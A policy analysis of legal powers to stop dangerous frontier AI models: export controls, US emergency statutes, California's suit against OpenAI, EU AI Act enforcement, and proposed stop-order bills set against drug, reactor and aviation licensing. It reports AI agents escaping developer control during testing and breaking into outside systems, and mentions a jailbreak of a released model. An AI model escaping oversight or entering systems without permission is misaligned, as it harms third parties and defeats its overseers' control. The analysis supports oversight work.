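The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips departs from the old advice on renting out computing power. However, as WilmerHale describes it, the rule restricts what companies may do with chips that are already subject to export controls. It offers little support for controlling a model that never leaves an American data centre. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of the most advanced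 models, which the Trump administration had never enforced. Without a listed control, the department relies more on letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that it could instead publish a control with technical criteria, using a category of the regulations meant for newly identified items, so that every developer would know when it needed a licence.

### Why export law does not reach American training

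Even if the courts accepted every part of the government's theory, export law would apply only when something reached a foreign person or a foreign country. Suppose that a company in Texas trains a dangerous model on its own chips, employs only citizens and permanent residents on the project, and uses the model only internally. The company has sent nothing abroad and released nothing to a foreign person. The Commerce Department could forbid it to export the weights, but the training could continue.

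If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, American staff could have kept testing Mythos, using it to write code, and training its successor under the June order. A control on the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein considers the best fit for export law, would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them.

That could still hurt a project badly, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers. A sudden ban on their access might in practice stop a training run by removing the people who keep it going. It might also remove the people who know how to fix the problem. Rozenshtein raises this danger, and the exemption that Lutnick gave Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June suggests that the government came to see it too. A company that expected such an order could keep foreign staff off its most sensitive projects, which would leave the government with even less influence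 over those projects.

One part of the regulations requires Americans themselves to have a licence to support the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the work of certain foreign military intelligence services. The Institute for Law & AI describes the definition of support as extremely broad, but a company that trains a general-purpose model for its own use does not normally provide such support.

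Export law is also weak against open publication. Putting secret data on the internet can count as an export, so the government, if it acted in time, might be able to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, the regulations generally don't cover them.

### Other federal powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. In some ways it reaches further than export law. The Treasury has already used it to bar companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the government would not have to prove that using a model is an export. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the act, and Harvard Law Review notes that a model's answers arguably qualify. The act also requires a foreign interest of some kind, so it would not help with the company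 in Texas.

The Defense Production Act comes closer, because it lets the president make companies put certain contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the president collect information, which is how Executive Order 14110 used it. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to turn these powers into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its conditions, or it could order a developer that did not meet them to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. Such an order could leave the developer with too few chips for the training run, even if every employee was American.

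Presidents have been reluctant to go so far. The government used the act to speed up production of masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it has not used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War. The Institute says that using this power against AI projects would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely. The objection that the act deals with production, not restrictions, would also be stronger against this use than it was against a duty to report.

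The government can also refuse to buy from a company. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label kept Anthropic's products out of military systems and barred contractors from using them in work for the Defense Department. A federal judge in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter its model to stop it doing work the military considered authorised (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply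 chain risk*).

Such a label can cost a company a lot of money, but it does not stop the company from training a model or selling it to anyone else. The case also shows why developers distrust broad powers. The Pentagon was punishing a company for having too many restrictions on its models. Four months later, the same administration issued the June order, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Amazon's warning was real, so this does not prove that the order was retaliation, but a law requiring published criteria and a judge's approval would make such suspicions easier to test.

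### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Courts can order a company to change how it trains and tests models, whatever the nationality of its staff. California is seeking such an order after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in an insecure environment without proper oversight.

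The state relies on two old and general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The law of public nuisance lets a court stop conduct that endangers a community. On this claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A judge would have to weigh the risks against the benefits without a technical standard.

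Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring and secure its test environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of these as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to

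80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. The state may count violations in other ways that produce a much larger total, but the order to change its practices and the loss of profits are the serious threats.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement reported in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November.

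The suit could cover the internal research model that caused most of the damage, whereas export law could not cover that model while only Americans used it. But Bonta filed the suit 18 weeks after the attack ended. A judge can issue a temporary order more quickly if the state shows that waiting would cause serious harm, which requires evidence of what is happening inside the company. The claim about misleading statements also depends on OpenAI's public promises, so a secretive developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground.

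### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's powers to block AI models are in the AI Act itself, so it doesn't have to rely on trade or consumer law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence of steps that starts with requests for documents and ends with removing the model from the market.

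| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand technical documents, test reports and other information | Whenever it is checking compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to source code if needed | When the documents are not enough, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the company to reduce a risk | When an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU |
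| 93 | Require the company to comply with its general duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When "necessary and appropriate" |

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" these measures, but a company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before making a request, the Commission can also discuss the problem with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.

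The text does not require an evaluation before a recall, so the Commission could in theory act quickly in an emergency. It would still have to justify the recall as necessary, and without an evaluation it might have little evidence beyond the company's own documents. Unlike Lutnick, it would be using a power that legislators designed for AI models and would not have to argue that answering a question counts as an export.

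It is unclear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers. Shortly before they took effect, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* described technical discussions with companies as a "first tool of choice" and said the office might use its formal powers if those discussions were not enough. The Commission's record with social media suggests that penalties will be slow. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large platforms in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph reports that the unit for the most advanced models is small, and that one study recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

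Companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This later deadline matters less each month for the most capable models, because developers replace them often.

The larger gap concerns models that a company never sells, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. The Hugging Face attack involved two OpenAI models. The Commission could demand documents about GPT-5.6 Sol and require its withdrawal, assuming that OpenAI offers it in the EU. The other, an unreleased research model, would probably be beyond the Commission's reach.

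The Commission might be able to narrow the gap. The Act's recitals exempt a purely internal model only if it is not essential to a product or service for others. Leading developers now use their own models to write much of the code behind what they sell, so the Commission could argue that these models are essential, though nobody knows whether a court would agree. The Commission's power over a model still in training is also uncertain. If the developer plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission under Article 52, and officials can then ask questions about it. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its general duties, reduce a risk, or remove a model from the market, but it does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission would probably have to present a pause in training as a way of reducing risk, and would first need an evaluation of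 the unfinished model to support it.

Britain has no AI law with comparable powers, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. The institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the American order of 12 June cut off its access to the model.

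## Emergency stop orders proposed in the US Congress

Several proposals in Congress would explicitly empower an American official or judge to stop a dangerous AI model, so the government would no longer have to rely on a strained reading of export law. The most detailed, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, would apply to training and internal use as well as release, regardless of the nationality of the developer's staff. Trahan has not yet published the full text of her revised bill, so the July 2026 version is still the best guide to how the power would work.

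### What the Commerce Secretary could order

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to have to register.

To make that finding, the Secretary must predict harm above the bill's figures for deaths and damage, and the model must contribute to that harm in one of three ways. It might give someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The bill excludes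 risks from the federal government's own lawful activity, so the Secretary could not use section 8 against a dangerous but lawful military use.

It is unclear how early in a training run the government could use the power to order a stop. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer whose run had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model. The government could answer that the bill also covers companies that have only started to train a frontier model, and that this coverage would make little sense if no such model existed until the run passed the threshold. Congress could settle the point by extending the power to any run that the developer plans to take past 10^26 FLOP.

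The Secretary would normally issue a provisional order first and then a final one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, while a final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them before making the finding, but section 8 does not require it to publish any. Before a provisional order, the developer gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

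An order can switch a model off completely, or restrict it only for certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while particular safeguards are missing. In June 2026, a Secretary with this power and enough evidence could have ordered Anthropic to block the jailbreak that Amazon had found while letting all other use of Fable continue. The order must describe any fix that would remove the danger, but the Secretary may issue it even if there is no fix. This matters for unmanageable risks, because a power limited to problems that the developer could correct would exclude the worst cases.

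The Secretary may also decide to do nothing, even if a verifier has referred an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Which people and models an order would cover

An order would bind the developer, its affiliated companies and any company that takes over their business. It would also bind anyone else who knows of the order and works with them on the activity it forbids. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer after learning of the order would therefore be violating it. The order would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

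Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover any model made by changing the weights of the one it names, so a developer could not avoid the order by altering the model. The changes the bill lists are further training, merging the model with another, storing the weights less precisely and removing some of them.

The order would also cover models that the developer creates later by training them "in substantial part" on the suspended model's answers, weights or internal activity. This is aimed at distillation, but the bill does not define "substantial". In the earlier example of distillation, a small model learned from 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. The answers made up

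10 billion / 15 trillion = 0.07 per cent

of the ordinary text, which hardly seems substantial, although they might account for much of the small model's dangerous ability. Congress could instead ask whether the new model had gained that ability from the suspended one. A distilled model that was finished before the order would escape unless the Secretary named it. So, probably, would a competitor's distilled copy, because the order would not bind a competitor that was acting independently.

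### The calendar

A provisional order takes effect on day 0, when the department serves it on the developer. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the department must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. If it decides on day d, the provisional order lapses on

day 45 or day d + 7, whichever comes first.

The Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, but cannot do so until the department has decided the hearing or day 10 has passed without a request. If the department takes the full 30 days, the calendar looks like this:

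| Developer asks for a hearing | Decision due | Provisional order lapses | Time left to issue a final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 | 7 days |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | 5 days |
| Never | No hearing | Day 45 | About 5 weeks, starting after day 10 |

A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on day 45 would run until day 135. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed.

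Under these deadlines, the provisional order can lapse before the department issues a final one. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the department decides six days late, the provisional order will have lapsed. If the developer asks on day 1, the department can be two weeks late and still issue a final order in time. A developer therefore has a tactical reason to wait, although waiting could also keep its model suspended for longer.

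Once a provisional order lapses, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, because the bill requires a provisional order to be in effect at the time. The Secretary also cannot issue a new provisional order unless the facts are materially different. The department could therefore lose its power to stop a model after day 45, even if the model were still just as dangerous. The same would happen if officials forgot to renew a final order. Congress could avoid this by keeping the provisional order in force until the department reaches a decision after the hearing, and letting a court end the order if the department stalls.

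### Court review and penalties

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer.

A developer generally cannot challenge a provisional order in court and must wait for a final order, which it can challenge in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for a ruling, and the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The government can defend an order fairly easily under this test, because judges ask whether the Secretary weighed the evidence and gave sensible reasons, not whether they would have made the same decision.

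The order against Anthropic in June lasted 18 days. Under section 8, a provisional order could last that long and end, and no judge could decide whether the evidence justified it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. Read literally, the exception does not cover a company that accepts that the law is constitutional but says the Secretary used it to punish the company for its opinions. That company would have to wait for a final order, which might never come.

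Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. That is slightly more than the smallest company in the bill's top tier spends on AI each day. Anyone who wilfully violates an order risks up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also get a court order requiring compliance without proving that the violation would cause irreparable harm. A developer cannot defend itself in such a case by arguing that a final order was invalid, so it has to obey first and challenge the order separately.

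### Four other proposals

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide from the start whether to halt a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for a halt, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger to the department. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. On that description, the draft would not cover a model that could help someone make nerve gas, whereas the FRONTIER Act could.

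A judge would have to approve a stop order, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* also reports. This seems stricter than Anthropic's June proposal, which would have let an agency act provisionally first. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the procedure need not be slow, but officials could not stop a project until they had prepared their evidence and persuaded a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

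The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before issuing an order. Companies would also have to maintain a way to shut their systems down. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

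The bill covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million H100-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the utilisation assumed earlier, which is slightly below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But if a company offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this condition would exclude most new models, including Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days when the government acted in June. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the detailed rules, might avoid this by treating a new model as a version of an older system.

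In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would let the government block the release of AI models and would impose a duty of care on companies. Companies would have to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

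*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes letting designated senior officials immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In American law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, a lower standard than showing that the harm is more likely than not.

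| Proposal | Who can stop a model | What they must show | What they can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use | In a House committee, with a revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of similar size, from fewer causes | Release or use | Anthropic was showing it to lawmakers in October |
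| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | An emergency such as loss of control | Systems offered to others | In a House committee |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | That the model is unsafe | Release | Talks had stalled by late September |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials, then a court after 72 hours | Present or imminent severe harm | Development, release and internal use | A proposal, not a bill |

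These differences would have mattered in the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never intended to release, so a power to block releases would not have helped. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, but this one began in a test. The FRONTIER Act could have covered internal use of the model, but the Secretary would have needed evidence in early July that the agents might cause more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. ARI sets no figure for severe harm, so its threshold might have been easier to meet. Under any of the proposals, officials would first have had to learn what was happening.

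Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, which will give him more influence in the next Congress if he has to reintroduce it. The prospects for a bill in the Senate are less clear. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill, and that Cruz thought a committee could not consider one until after the election. Republicans will lose control of the Senate's committees in January.

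### Favouritism and haste

Critics of the June order objected that the government had acted without clear rules. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that policy experts warned that improvised action could weaken American leadership in AI. The same worry applies to section 8, because an official could suspend a company's model to help a favoured competitor or to punish the company for criticising the president.

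The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee who often deals with the industry. Lau and colleagues reported that House Democrats began investigating in November whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China get restricted chips. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nobody has shown that the holdings affected any decision, but an official with the power to suspend models would face similar suspicions each time an order helped one company at another's expense.

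A hasty order could also be expensive. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 45 days would cost about $216 million at the rental price assumed earlier. The developer could use the chips for other work, but it might also lose customers and fall behind its competitors.

The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against abuse. The Secretary must write down the facts and reasons for an order, which makes it harder to invent a danger. Because of the time limits, the department must repeatedly justify a long suspension. Congress must receive a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days, and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The Secretary must publish final orders, though the department can remove sensitive details.

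These safeguards are much weaker during the first 45 days. The Secretary does not have to publish a provisional order, and does not have to provide the written finding until the final order. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would have appointed that official and does not need their agreement. The bill also lacks a rule from Anthropic's June proposal that the government must hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standard. That rule would make it harder to target one company.

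ARI's 72-hour limit protects better against abuse, because an official who wanted to punish a company would have to defend the order to a judge within days. Honest officials might need more than three days to test a model, but they would only have to request an extension by then, and the order would remain in force while the court considered the request. Congress could combine this early review with section 8's detailed rules on what an order can cover.

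### Making section 8 the only route

A president might try to avoid these safeguards by using another law. To prevent this, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

This would not necessarily have prevented the June order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain or use Anthropic's models, which is not the same as an imminent catastrophic risk. Another Secretary could give the same reason and argue that section 8 did not apply. The clause makes section 8 harder to avoid, because the developer could reply that it covers any action based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but a judge would have to decide what the real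 reason was.

The clause could also hinder the response to a real crisis. Suppose AI agents on a developer's own computers begin attacking hospitals and the developer is slow to respond. If the FBI disconnected those computers, it would restrict the developer's internal use of the model, and the developer could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to do that. The FBI might answer that it was stopping a crime, but officials should not have to argue about this during an attack. If the agents had spread to other people's servers, the clause would probably not prevent the FBI from shutting down those servers, because that would not restrict the developer's internal use.

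In most emergencies the Secretary could issue a provisional order quickly enough. But the Secretary might hesitate, or an earlier order might have lapsed because the department missed a deadline. The government could not then use export law, the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers to address the same catastrophic risk. Congress could reduce this danger by exempting police action against an attack in progress and letting other agencies act for up to 72 hours while the Secretary decides. Anthropic's draft would need similar exceptions, since it also bars other agencies from suspending a model.

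States would keep some power to act, because the clause applies only to federal officials and the bill preserves general state laws that do not target AI developers. California could still ask a court to change how a company tests its models, as it has in its case against OpenAI.

### Opponents of a new power

President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that he also wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson has been more cautious, saying that Congress cannot rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Some in the industry fear that strict rules would slow the adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast reports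 that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March that an overly restrictive approach not matched to the risk might face legal challenges.

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has good reason to oppose these bills. Officials would probably use a new power more often than a legally doubtful one, and each mistake would delay useful work. But the June order showed that the government can stop a model without a new law, and ARI claims that the administration now regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria. If ARI is right, companies that oppose a statute for fear of government interference could end up with less protection than the FRONTIER Act would give them.

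Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, so they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with wide Republican support could get those votes, which gives Trahan a reason to keep Obernolte's support.

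### Critics who want stronger laws

Many safety and consumer groups think an emergency power is not enough. In September, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many others signed a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They want the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also want independent audits to be compulsory and states to be able to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

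They argue that an emergency order comes too late to replace ordinary regulation. Under section 8, a company could take poor precautions for months without facing a suspension, as long as no catastrophe was imminent. The FRONTIER Act does require minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks, but its emergency power does not depend on them. ARI would connect the frameworks more closely to the power to stop work. Each framework would have to state when the developer would stop development or use, and if officials disputed whether a precaution was good enough, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. This would allow earlier action than section 8, but it could also let officials hold up a project for a long time by refusing to settle a technical disagreement.

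In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, announcing plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or using "artificial superintelligence". WLRN reports that their definition includes systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, as well as systems capable of overthrowing the government. Under a ban, officials would not have to prove that a particular disaster was imminent, but they would have to decide which models it covered. AI already outperforms experts on some tasks and does worse on others, so the law would need to specify how many abilities a model must have, and at what level, before the ban applied.

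## Approval in advance, as for drugs, reactors and aircraft

Under prior approval, also called licensing, the law forbids an activity until a regulator permits it. Developers have to apply for permission, so officials learn of every lawful project. If officials find someone training a model without permission, they can stop the work without first showing that the model is dangerous, as they would have to under an emergency order.

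Requiring approval in advance also means that the applicant has to wait when officials are slow, whereas a project carries on until they issue an emergency order. The applicant therefore has a good reason to send complete evidence early. But a licence requirement does not reveal people who ignore it, just as nuclear declarations did not reveal Iraq's secret programme.

No US law requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases an AI model. In other industries, US regulators have approved risky work for decades and have sometimes stopped it afterwards.

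### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified researchers, and an application with too little information to assess the risk. The agency can also impose a hold on a later, larger trial if it is clearly too badly designed to meet its aims.

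Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, FDA officials first try to settle the problem with the company. If that fails, the head of the relevant review division usually makes the decision and can order the hold by telephone. The FDA then has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. The company must answer every deficiency, the agency reviews the answer within 30 days, and the trial stays on hold until the agency lifts the order. The FDA can impose a temporary hold quickly, but to end permission for a trial altogether, it normally has to propose this first and let the company respond, according to the eCFR.

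A similar rule could work for AI training. Developers settle a model's design one to three months before training, so a 30-day review could usually take place while they prepare. A regulator could also impose partial holds. When the FDA suspends a trial, researchers may not recruit new participants, and current patients normally stop taking the drug, but the agency can let patients continue if stopping would be unsafe. An AI regulator could similarly bar new customers from a model while giving a hospital that relied on it time to switch to another.

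A trial may begin if the FDA does nothing, so this system works only if the agency has enough staff to read every application within a month.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactor builders need explicit permission, however long it takes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes two routes in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. A company can obtain a construction permit and later an operating licence, as the owners of today's plants did, or apply for a combined licence. The NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the law requires a public hearing before it issues a construction permit.

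TerraPower, a company chaired by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming. The NRC planned a 27-month review and finished in 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. If the largest AI training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow by a factor of

5^1.5 ≈ 11

in 18 months, so a developer that waited that long would start with an outdated plan. TerraPower did not waste all of its waiting time, however. It began building the non-nuclear parts of the plant in June 2024, a month after the formal review started. An AI developer could similarly build its data centre and run small experiments while it waited for permission to begin the main run.

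Training a model resembles building a reactor, and using it resembles operating one, but a permit to train a model would have to include many of the precautions that a reactor needs only once it has fuel. This is because someone could steal or use a half-trained model, whereas a half-built reactor without fuel cannot melt down.

The NRC can also suspend a licence. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the company can ordinarily challenge such an order before it takes effect. But the NRC can make the order effective at once if public health or safety requires it, or if a violation is wilful. Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the company normally has 20 days to demand a hearing, and can ask the hearing officer to set aside the order's immediate effect. The company must produce evidence that the order rests on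 suspicion or error, and NRC staff must then persuade the officer that "adequate evidence" supports it. The officer may not pause the order in the meantime. Even if the officer sides with the company, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase, "adequate evidence", for its emergency orders on AI. The bill does not define the phrase, so judges might look to the nuclear rule for guidance. Unlike the bill's emergency orders, an NRC order does not lapse after 45 days, so the agency cannot lose its power over a dangerous reactor by missing a deadline.

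### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and each finished plane needs its own certificate. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf.

This arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The agency had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw around 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

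In October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond if MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, activated in error, and let the aircraft keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more could crash over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March and lifted its order on 18 November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, and the FAA required new training for pilots.

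An AI regulator could easily make the same mistakes. Developers know their models best, so officials will be tempted to let them run the important tests. Developers also keep changing models after testing them, as Boeing changed MCAS, so an approval has to specify which changes require a new review. The FAA needed an emergency power even though it had already approved the aircraft, so governments that license AI would still need orders like those in the FRONTIER Act.

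### Mines and gain-of-function research

Mine inspectors can act faster than any of these agencies. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, except the people needed to fix the problem. The order does not need a judge's approval and lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The mine's operator can challenge it before an independent commission.

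The Act also usefully defines a danger as "imminent" if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can remove it. Applied to AI, this test would compare the time until harm with the time the developer needs to fix the problem. If a developer needed a week to block a jailbreak and attackers could use it within days, the danger would be imminent. AI inspectors would have a harder job than mine inspectors, though, because they have no measurement that settles the matter as quickly as measuring methane or seeing a cracked roof.

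The United States stopped funding some biology research without forbidding it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a virus might become more dangerous. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work, including those with private funding, to stop voluntarily. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of funding.

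Anyone with private money could have continued legally. This gap would be much larger in AI, because companies pay for nearly all of the largest training runs themselves. A government that wants to control those runs has to license them.

| Activity | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Speed | Who must prove what | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Unreasonable risk, or too little information | Usually an FDA division head | Within hours, by telephone | The company must resolve each deficiency | FDA reviewers |
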